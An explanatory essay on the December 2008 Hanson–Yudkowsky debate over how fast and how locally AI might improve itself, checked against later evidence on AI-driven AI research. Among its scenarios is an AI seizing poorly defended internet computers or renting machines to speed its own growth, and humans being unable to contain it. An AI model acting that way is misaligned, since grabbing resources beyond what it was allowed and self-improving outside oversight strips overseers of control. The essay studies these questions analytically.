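# Overcoming Bias in December 2008: the end of the Hanson–Yudkowsky takeoff debate and the first Fun Theory posts

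## The blog, the two debaters and the dispute on 1 December 2008

Overcoming Bias was a group blog about systematic mistakes in human thinking. In November and December 2008 its two main contributors, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, used it to argue about the future of artificial intelligence. They agreed that machines would more likely than not reach human-level intelligence within a century, and that few events in history would matter as much. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. The debate wound down in the second week of December without agreement, and Yudkowsky spent much of the rest of the month writing about what a good future would contain.

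The blog usually covered psychology, microeconomics, statistics and decision theory, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*, and AI was a sideline. Hanson gave his reason for the blog in *Is Overcoming Bias Important?*. He argued that anyone with a cause will meet people who disagree, and that those people are usually more right than one thinks, so one should work on one's own errors before signing up to the cause. Two writers who held that view could not easily dismiss a lasting disagreement with each other. They also both knew Robert Aumann's theorem that two ideally rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who have common knowledge of each other's estimates, must arrive at the same estimate. The statistician Olle Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, thought this added tension to the exchange, since by the debaters' own standard at least one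 of them had to be reasoning badly. He doubted the standard itself, because nobody can show which starting beliefs are correct.

Hanson was an associate professor at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to a moderator at one of his talks, he had earlier spent nine years working on AI, Bayesian statistics and hypertext publishing at Lockheed and NASA. He was best known for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation he had helped to start in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As a teenager in 1996, he had argued that if computing speed doubles every two years of research, AIs doing that research would double their own speed in two years, then in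 one, then in six months, and so on. By 2008 he had given up that argument. He now held that human engineers had produced the trend, and that nobody could simply extend it past the point where other minds took over their work.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had different ways of thinking, and Yudkowsky gave an example in a post of 18 November, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). When they met at a conference in Oxford, Hanson proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that his view should yield numbers.

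That book, a free ebook of about 730 pages from MIRI, is the easiest way to read the debate, but it is not an exact copy. After the community site LessWrong was founded in 2009, Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, according to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*, and Yudkowsky's posts moved to LessWrong. The original posts are on those two sites, and the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists them all. The ebook's foreword mentions minor updates and corrections; Haggstrom called the editing "gentle but nontrivial". The ebook often replaces "Singularity" with "Intelligence Explosion", even in the title of a post from June 2008, and uses the Singularity Institute's later name. The order can also mislead, because a post by Hanson from February 2010 sits among those of 1 December 2008, and another, *AI Go Foom*, is dated 10 November although it opens by quoting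 a post of the 18th.

### Terms

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff, or "foom", lasts hours or weeks, and a soft one lasts years or decades. In a local takeoff, a single AI or project leaves all others behind. In a shared takeoff, the gains spread through the economy, so rivals, suppliers and customers grow together.

Speed and locality are separate questions, but faster growth turns the same lead time into a larger lead in ability. Suppose one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is about 9 per cent more capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is some 8,000 times more capable. Much of the debate was about whether anything could grow at something like the faster rate while its neighbours did not.

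Yudkowsky's candidate was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns the algorithms it thinks with, so that each gain helps to produce the next. He credited the idea of such an "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good. Yudkowsky's own name is associated with Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals are known to be good and stay fixed as it changes itself. Early in the debate, in mid-November, Hanson wrote as if an "unfriendly" innovation were one that let a single competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be more powerful than everyone else and still be Friendly, if its values kept it from killing people or ordering them about. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence.

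### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson opened the November round on the 12th by describing an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. The company plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main gains to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the innovation would have to be in the same class as animal brains or human brains. Hanson's list of great transitions also included farming and industry, but Yudkowsky thought farming was too low a standard.

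The next day, 15 November, Hanson offered a real case in *Friendly Teams*. Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer, had proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext in a single public demonstration. Hanson thought that if any group could pull far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, it was this one. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He asked why, if the UberTool plan is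 unreasonable, the same plan is reasonable for a small team of AI minds, or for a single one.

Yudkowsky answered that the loop in Engelbart's laboratory was too weak, because better tools helped the engineers with peripheral tasks but did not improve the brains that did the thinking. Haggstrom offered rough figures: writing might take up 2 per cent of research time, so a perfect word processor could save at most 2 per cent, while the thinking inside an AI might account for 90 per cent. But he also asked whether this was really a difference in kind, since other bottlenecks would take over in the second case too. Taken literally, his figures partly support both men. Removing 90 per cent of the work would make research ten times faster, but that would not be an explosion unless the AI also found ways to shrink the remaining tenth.

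So the Engelbart case is good evidence that a feedback loop does not by itself produce a runaway, but much weaker evidence about a loop that includes the researcher's own mind, because Engelbart never had that kind of loop.

### A world of emulations

Hanson also expected something enormous, and he thought it would come from copying brains. An emulation, or "em" (a name he suggested in the comments during the debate), is a human brain scanned and run as software. Gizmodo, in a piece on his work, described how someone might make one. A neuroscientist scans a particular brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, fits a mathematical model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and combines the models into a working model of the whole brain. The method is attractive because nobody has to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson guessed from current trends that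 it would take about two to six decades. Programming human-level intelligence directly seemed slower to him, since most older AI researchers thought success was many decades off.

On 22 November, in *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson described how brain emulations might reach the market. Most projects would fail within a decade, and others would learn from them what not to try. Eventually one would produce a clearly sane and cooperative emulation and attract heavy investment. Because Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. Developers would then work on cutting costs. He expected several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily, mostly from many small improvements, and further savings to be harder. Somebody would begin selling emulations once they cost less than the wages of some profession. Regulators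 and customers would need months or years to adjust. The leader might make trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but know-how would leak and competitors would follow.

This takeoff is shared and, by the definitions above, soft, but the change would still be drastic. Hanson had studied the long record of growth and found that its rate jumped suddenly a few times, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Extending the series, he expected the next jump to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. Haggstrom, a statistician, thought the data set was too small and the explanation of why the pattern should persist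 too weak.

Other contributors doubted that even Hanson's world of emulations would stay shared. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, argued that because emulations can be copied, a project could scan a few loyal experts and have millions of skilled workers with identical aims, a more cohesive cartel than any in history. Hanson answered that commercial projects would choose people for sanity and earning power rather than loyalty, and that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Yudkowsky objected instead that emulations were only people in silicon, and that anyone able to make their software a thousand times more efficient without driving them mad could also upgrade their minds. On that view, Hanson's scenario would lead to self-improving AI rather than replace it.

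### The two positions as December opened

In his post *Setting the Stage* on 18 November, Hanson had given a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky to be giving it more than 10 per cent. The gap is wide for anyone deciding what to work on, but narrower than the tone of some of the comments suggests.

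On 30 November Hanson tried to set out the whole of Yudkowsky's case, as he understood it, in a post called *Stuck In Throat*. On this account, people will probably get human-level AI some time in the next few decades by having a stupid AI make itself smarter. The process begins slowly, and the world may not notice it, but then the AI goes from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week. It can outpace its society because it can change its basic mental architecture and humans cannot. Current architectures are so poor that an AI starting from one would take forever, so success has to come from deep, mathematical insight into better ones. Once the AI is much smarter than people, they cannot contain it, and they can infer little about what it wants from how it behaved while it was weak. Its makers know what it wants only if they have carefully proven it. If they cannot stop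 everyone else from trying, the only reasonable course is to be first, with a Friendly AI.

Hanson accepted the last step, given the others. He found the speed hardest to believe. An AI that doubled its abilities in, say, an hour would be far out of line with past growth, with what past trends implied and with what most of the AI researchers he had talked to believed. He also doubted that humans would soon find new architectures that made so much difference. A smaller doubt was that no single measure of "smarts" might sum up the abilities of very different AIs. He also suggested that the makers might be able to slow an AI down as it neared human level and examine its goals, or that fast emulations could keep track of it.

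Hanson's objection to a single winner is not on that list, but it underlies the objections that are. He wrote that the speed mattered because the takeoff would be so much shorter than one team's lead over another and the time others would need to react. Yudkowsky certainly read him that way. On 1 December, in his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he restated his claim as a "fast, local" increase in capability, which would take weeks or hours and produce an AI able to deliver quickly advances that would take humans decades. He noted that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". He promised to deal with both objections and tried to do so in his posts over the next ten days.

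| December 2008 | On the blog |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | The last part of the debate. Yudkowsky posts daily, from *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1st) and *Hard Takeoff* (2nd) to *What I Think, If Not Why* (11th). Hanson's replies include *Wrapping Up* and *What Core Argument?* |
| 15 | Yudkowsky's *Not Taking Over the World*, which the ebook places at the end of the debate |
| 17–25 | The first posts on Fun Theory, Yudkowsky's inquiry into what would make a very long life in a very good future worth living, beginning with *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* |
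| 27–28 | Posts on AI and personhood: *Nonperson Predicates*, *Nonsentient Optimizers* and *Can't Unbirth a Child* |
| 29–31 | More Fun Theory, which runs on into January |

The dates of Yudkowsky's posts come from LessWrong, which uses Universal Time, so some are a day later than on the original blog. *Nonperson Predicates*, for example, is timestamped 1:47 a.m. on 27 December, when it was still the evening of the 26th in the United States.

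## Yudkowsky's argument that AI would improve itself suddenly, and how it has fared

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, posted on 1 December, Yudkowsky argued that none of the processes behind past growth had produced anything that could rewrite the process itself. Evolution produced human brains, and human brains produced science, but no scientist had used science to redesign the brain. An AI that worked on its own algorithms would remove that limit, so he thought nobody could predict its growth from past trends.

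Yudkowsky divided problem-solving into five levels. The object level is the problem itself, such as building a bridge. Knowledge is what the builder knows about gravity, and metaknowledge is what people know about finding things out, such as the methods of science. The cognitive level consists of the brain's own algorithms, which people use without knowing how they work. The metacognitive level above it is the process that built those algorithms, which is natural selection for humans and programmers for an AI.

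Someone might ask an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories, which is an object-level task. But the AI stores its own memories by the existing method, so if it finds a better one, it can install it in itself, and the object level becomes the metacognitive level. Yudkowsky often met people who said that humanity already improved itself this way. He replied that farming may feed more inventors but doesn't change their neurons.

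Yudkowsky then used history to guess how AI self-improvement would go. Natural selection is a blind search of roughly constant strength, and it seems to have improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, so he saw no sign that better brains had become much harder to find. (Hanson thought a factor of four was far from enough to show this.) Human brains then stayed about the same for ten thousand years while technology grew exponentially or faster. If constant brains could do that, he reasoned, brains that improved along with the technology should produce even faster growth.

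In mathematical terms, Yudkowsky replaced y = f(t), where progress depends on the time that has passed, with dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress so far. Someone who spends the interest on a bond earns y = mt, a straight line. Someone who reinvests it has dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential e^(mt). If the original curve is already exponential, the same replacement gives dy/dt = e^y, whose solution reaches infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why he did not expect old trends to continue, though he did not think that solving them could really describe an AI.

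Self-improvement does not always lead to rapid progress. A compiler that optimises its own code gets one boost, perhaps 50 per cent, and never improves again. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of around 1980, searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. It improved some of these, which led to a few further changes, but then its progress stalled. Yudkowsky thought both systems were far too weak to keep improving once they had used up their few opportunities. He concluded that a self-improving process "should either flatline or blow up". He compared a soft takeoff to a narrow keyhole because it would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

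### Spare hardware and AI theory

On 2 December, in *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky described more ways an AI might jump ahead without cleverly redesigning itself. He imagined one running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds paid work and rents more machines. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five. Later improvements also run on the larger system, so each is more likely to lead to another. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, where the atoms behave as before but the chain reaction sustains itself once the pile passes a certain size.

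A hardware overhang is existing computing power that an AI could suddenly start to use. Yudkowsky suspected a subtler one in the speed of ordinary chips, which ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. Anyone who learned how to make such chips think might immediately get thought at computer speed.

Yudkowsky expected the real intelligence explosion to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. Before then, it could tinker with its own code, but people would still supply the ideas behind its design. He guessed that an AI would gain this ability at about the time it could handle the usual range of things humans handle, but admitted that he based this only on an untrustworthy intuition.

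### Researchers who run on their own chips

One commenter objected that chip engineers already used computers, so the loop was nothing new. Yudkowsky answered on 5 December, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that this loop existed but was weak. He tested its strength by imagining a change in the output and estimating how much the rate of progress would change. The doubling time for chips was eighteen months. He guessed that it would rise to nineteen if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, and fall to seventeen if they received sealed ones from 2018.

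He then supposed that the engineers were themselves emulations running on Intel's chips, with robots and sensors that speed up at the same rate. Doubling the speed of a chip still takes eighteen months of the engineers' own time, so the first doubling takes eighteen calendar months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. That sum assumes that their speed changes only at each doubling. If every small gain takes effect at once, the total is 18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 26 months. Physical limits stop the process before the speed becomes infinite.

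Obstacles would also cause shorter delays. Yudkowsky considered a ten-year stall in chip progress from 2020. By then, the thinking speed of engineers who started in 2008 would have doubled eight times, making them 256 times faster, so the stall would last about two weeks for the outside world.

Yudkowsky did not think any of this would happen, and he found merely faster minds less interesting than smarter ones. The example also depends heavily on the robots. If each generation of chips doubles the speed but takes three months to make and test, however fast the engineers think, then no doubling takes less than three months. Growth would be a very fast exponential instead of an explosion, and that is the kind of curve he thought would need a special coincidence. He did allow that sensors and manipulators might be the limit, in which case their rate of improvement would set the pace.

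### Hanson's objections

Hanson objected to the method as much as to the conclusion. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, on 3 December, he argued that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should first test them on nearby matters with plenty of evidence. Yudkowsky asked which ideas, tested before humans existed, would have let anyone foresee human intelligence. Hanson granted that an observer at that time might not have known enough to do so.

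Yudkowsky gave a longer answer in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, where he argued that the past usually fits more than one theory. Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, might hold per calendar year or per year of researchers' thinking, and nobody can tell which until researchers think faster. Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper, which put machine workers into a standard growth model. Yudkowsky complained that the paper made labour cheaper but never considered minds faster than human ones. The complaint was fair, because the dispute was about what faster minds would do.

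In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* Hanson compared the takeoff argument to a start-up's sales forecast. The founder has studied many models of demand and found that nearly all predict either very slow or very fast growth. The fast ones bring in billions, so even a 0.1 per cent chance of one seems to justify investing a million. Hanson objected that million-dollar investments rarely return billions, and that the number of models predicting explosive growth is no evidence of how often it happens. He added that feedback loops are common and need not cause explosive growth. For example, better transport allows a more specialised economy, which builds better transport, but growth does not explode. Hanson also argued that returns diminish because people make the easiest gains first.

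Yudkowsky replied that growth at Microsoft and Google had in fact accelerated sharply. He also argued that economies slow down because of bad incentives, regulation and clumsy organisation, which a single mind would escape. This addresses some causes of diminishing returns, but a single mind would also run out of easy improvements.

Hanson also predicted fast change. He forecast that the economy would come to double somewhere between every week and every month, which would be 180 to 780 times faster than now if it currently doubles about every fifteen years.

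### How narrow is the keyhole?

Diminishing returns alone do not determine whether an AI would improve itself suddenly. A simple model of self-improvement is dy/dt = y^p, where y is the AI's ability, starting at 1, and p measures how strongly ability speeds up further gains.

| p | Ability at t = 2 | Ability at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 9 | infinite |
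| 1.5 | infinite | – |

With p = 0.5 the returns diminish strongly, yet at t = 10 the AI is 36 times as capable as at the start and still improving. Progress flatlines only if the rate of improvement falls to about zero, as it did when EURISKO ran out of useful changes. Yudkowsky was right that growth is exactly exponential only if p is exactly 1, but a soft takeoff doesn't have to be exponential. It only has to take years, which depends on the unit of time as well as on p. If a unit is one week, p = 0.5 gives a 36-fold gain in ten weeks, which is a hard takeoff. If a unit is five years, the explosion takes 50 years even with p = 1.1.

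The outcome therefore depends on p, which can't be read directly from history. Suppose that chip speed rises as some power of all the research effort ever put into chips. If the industry increases its effort exponentially, speed also rises exponentially, whatever the power is. But if a team of fixed size runs on the chips it designs, that power becomes the p in the table. Moore's Law is therefore compatible with both a gentle climb and an explosion. Yudkowsky had noticed the problem in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, where he wrote that Moore's Law might reflect ever larger investment and diminishing returns, but his chip calculation the next day left that possibility out.

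### What he allowed and what happened

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, on 3 December, Yudkowsky listed the paths his analysis allowed. In the one he feared most, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand intelligence, and then rapidly becomes far more intelligent. In another, programmers with deep insight build a mind and can prove that its changes to itself are safe. He thought only this path could produce a Friendly AI.

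Yudkowsky also described a slower case that falls between these. In it, programmers build a mind that does many things well but cannot handle AI theory, and they improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps up to average human ability. The mind already uses huge amounts of hardware, or gains little from more, so a hundredfold increase does not trigger a sudden jump in ability. He thought this case less likely and said it would count to some degree as a "hit against me".

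He ruled out two paths for a single AI. It could not improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Nor could programmers push it smoothly past that level, into the mildly superhuman, without its coming to understand its own workings and exploding. (He also ruled out Hanson's shared economy of specialised AIs, which belongs to the argument about one AI or many.)

Large language models, which learn by predicting text and then train further on particular tasks, have mostly followed the slower case. For several years human researchers drove the improvement, and the models got better from one release to the next without stalling or exploding. The match is imperfect because developers got much of the improvement by adding hardware. The models also did not stop at average ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported that an OpenAI model had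 begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At least in some fields, AI is near the smooth superhuman path that Yudkowsky said should not happen. This does not cleanly refute his argument, because the models are uneven and now do some AI research themselves.

His guess about hardware has held up less well. In a comment of 2 December, he suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of 2008, or even of 1996, though he said he had no real numbers behind this. Companies now build AI campuses that draw about a gigawatt, as much electricity as several million desktops. He was guessing at what a good enough designer could do, so current practice doesn't refute him. But the methods people found needed nearly all the hardware they could get. This weakens his picture of an AI that suddenly spreads onto thousands of times more computing power,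 because the leading models already occupy the largest data centres. A much more efficient algorithm would change this, since those data centres would then have computing power to spare.

### AI research done by AI

Until recently nobody could test the feedback loop itself. The best evidence so far comes from the evaluation group METR, which sent staff to work inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. If we apply Yudkowsky's Intel test to these figures, removing the AI would cut the pace from 2 times the old rate to 1.2, a loss of 40 per cent, whereas his guess for Intel works out at about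 5 per cent.

The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for crediting AI. Other evidence offers some support. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagreed with him.

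A doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's figure. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, so better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. Finding algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she put the present figure at perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty. Her calculation therefore includes Hanson's point about low-hanging fruit, yet she wrote that extending it naively gives superintelligence within a year. Diminishing returns increase how much AI must help, but they do not stop the self-improvement loop if that help grows fast enough.

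In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a more ordinary explanation in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through problems. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models show a similar single break a year later, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same technique later. Epoch AI also found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models in three of its four measures of capability. On this reading, the gain resembles one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man who buys a single bond and spends the interest, so that his income rises once and then stays level. A single doubling of the pace fits this account as well as it fits compound growth, and only the next few years of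 progress can show which is right.

OpenAI's figures are more dramatic and harder to interpret. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it receives any further training. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that produced the mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record. On those lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

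AI need not have caused the break, even though it looks like a takeoff curve. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power that was already available. If so, the jump came from a hardware overhang, one of the mechanisms in *Hard Takeoff*, but people rather than an AI made it usable. The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of the graph might be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted it.

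Loss also leaves out a good deal about a model's abilities. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gave their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph, in a remark Mowshowitz quoted, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. That is consistent with his declining to put numbers on the curve in 2008, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the curve must include a sudden jump.

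Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity when an AI became able to do AI theory, but the evidence is already fairly clear that this ability has come piecemeal, with AI taking on a growing share of the work while people still direct it. His "flatline or FOOM" claim is mainly about a later stage, when AI does all of the work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asked whether progress would then keep accelerating even if computing power stayed fixed. He took METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is closer, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. A doubling of the pace without a shortage of computing power for experiments rules out the view that such shortages slow progress immediately, but they could still slow it later. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so progress would have to wait for larger machines. Nobody has yet run AI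 research without human researchers for long enough to find out whether progress would keep accelerating, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argued that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight while they remain so unsure about alignment.

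## One AI or many, and why the debate ended without agreement

For one AI to leave all others behind, its gains must also not spread to its rivals. Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that they wouldn't. He was arguing against what he took to be Hanson's view, that many specialised AIs would trade knowledge and skills and outdo people only as a group.

He first doubted that such specialists could exist. He argued that a human skill comes from many parts of the brain passing information to one another. A machine with humanlike ability in just one field would be like a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A machine could beat people at chess by inhuman methods, as IBM's Deep Blue had. But research in biology requires new hypotheses and long-range planning, and a machine that could do it should be able to learn many other jobs.

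This prediction has held up well. The leading AI systems are general models that can write code, do mathematics and answer questions about biology, and no company has had to build a separate mind for each profession. Yudkowsky later claimed more than this. He recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and he thought GPT-3 had shown that even simple designs generalise widely. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's predictions, reports that a search of the ebook did not find the remark. In 2008 he clearly predicted that AI would be general, but he did not clearly predict that a simple design would be enough to achieve this.

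### Trading what an AI has learned

Yudkowsky's other argument was that AIs would find it hard to trade knowledge and code improvements. In 2008 nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI program. A chess programmer could get a database of games, but the program still had to do its own learning. Suppose two AIs running the same code each see an apple for the first time, form a concept of it and build further ideas on that concept. Yudkowsky thought their thoughts would then be "effectively written in a different language". AIs with different designs would find it even harder to exchange ideas. Code improvements would also be hard to trade, since an AI can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI built differently. Only AIs that understood AI theory could adapt a rival's code, and he thought a takeoff would have started before many of those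 existed.

Hanson answered on 6 December in *Shared AI Wins*. He wrote that new technologies first appear in many forms and then converge on one that later seems obvious. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail were among the forms that were abandoned. Yudkowsky had seen incompatible designs at AI conferences, but Hanson thought that was how visionaries work, and that commercial developers try much harder to follow standards. He also argued that groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch.

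Designs did converge. Nearly all leading language models are versions of one architecture, the transformer, and a real improvement to it would also help with speech and images. For such reasons *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judged Hanson the clear winner on the trade in both knowledge and algorithms. Commenters disputed the verdict on knowledge. One wrote that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. Engineers can merge two networks by averaging their weights, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Another commenter thought this of little use for most large language models, because the two networks must share a starting point and their early training.

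So Yudkowsky was largely right that it would be hard for AIs to trade the insides of their minds. He was wrong that this would keep gains local, because developers can train one model on another's answers, a method called distillation that works even if the two models' internal workings differ. By 2023 hobbyists were using it to pass knowledge from OpenAI's GPT-4 to versions of LLaMA, a smaller model from Meta that they could run themselves. Yudkowsky had said that AIs would need a special language to share what they knew, but ordinary human language is enough for models trained on text. He also wrote mainly about AIs trading with each other, whereas people have carried most of the ideas between projects by publishing papers and changing jobs.

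So far the takeoff looks shared. In late 2026 several companies are still competing to build the strongest model, and the best downloadable models are some months behind. Techniques spread at a similar pace. If nostalgebraist's account of the reasoning models is right, Anthropic got the same jump in progress about a year after OpenAI.

However, this evidence comes from a period when progress took months or years, and in a hard takeoff the same delays would leave rivals far behind. Companies can also keep their best models to themselves, and nobody can distil a model without seeing its answers. The high cost of hardware counts against the "brain in a box in a basement" that came up often when the two men debated again in 2011, but it also leaves few companies able to compete.

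### Cyc, and whether knowledge matters more than design

Hanson distinguished a system's content, which is its many small modular features, from its architecture, which is its most important and least modular features. The distinction matters to whether one AI would pull ahead or many would advance together, because a large community can build up content together, while a new architecture might give its inventor a sudden lead.

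In *I Heart Cyc*, posted on 1 December, Hanson defended Douglas Lenat's Cyc, an AI project that relied on content. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that AIs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. He planned for people to enter common-sense knowledge into Cyc by hand until the system had enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. A typical entry might link "Bob" to "engineer" by the relation "works as". Hanson found the plan reasonable, though he admitted that Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little hope of human-level AI soon.

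Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed a test: replace every English name in a program with a random string and see what the program can still do. Deep Blue would play the same chess. Cyc might still be able to count, but nothing would connect its symbol for Paris to a city. Hanson objected that a person who heard every word replaced with a random string couldn't hold a conversation either. Language models suggest that both were partly right. They receive words as arbitrary code numbers, much as in Yudkowsky's test, and learn which ones go together from patterns in vast amounts of text. Symbols can therefore carry knowledge with enough connections among them, and Cyc had few connections beyond those its staff typed in.

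Yudkowsky was right about Cyc itself. The leading models do not need its database, and by 2011 Hanson granted that Lenat had perhaps "sought the wrong content or format". Hanson had also expected AIs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, but the opposite happened.

That leaves open whether content matters. In *Shared AI Wins* Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether a growing baby wasn't an example of this. Hanson replied that genes prepare a baby to notice certain patterns, and that parents direct its attention and tell it a lot. He argued that an AI would also have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

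Developers of language models have in a sense done what both men described. They fed text to a fairly simple network, and it picked up grammar, facts and some reasoning that nobody had coded by hand, which is close to what Hanson dismissed as fantasy. But the text was a large share of everything people have written, so the models inherited human content, and choosing that content takes a lot of work. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for the data, more than for the architecture. The models' success supports Yudkowsky's view of how a machine can learn, but also Hanson's view that it needs human content to learn from. Hanson's point probably matters more to the question of one AI or many, since rival companies can collect much the same text.

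The two men had argued over a similar case in 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. The program had used none of the human knowledge about Go built up over centuries, and played better as a result. One laboratory had pulled ahead without buying specialised parts from a wider market. In about two years, Go programs had gone from having no chance against professionals to being far better than them, without any AI redesigning itself.

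Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that this was one more. He doubted that one system could outdo the rest of the world across everything an economy does. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the strongest broad systems turned out to be.

Language models, now the broadest systems available, also support both men's views. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post, thought that much of its argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a plain transformer with a lot of computing power beat all sorts of specialised programs. The design is simpler than Hanson expected, but a trained model also contains an enormous amount of content in its billions of weights, which hold most of its complexity.

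Go was also an unusually easy case for learning without people, because a program can play as many games as it needs and the rules always determine who won. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started. Reasoning models now learn in a similar way from problems with checkable answers, but only after training on human text.

### Building AI without understanding it

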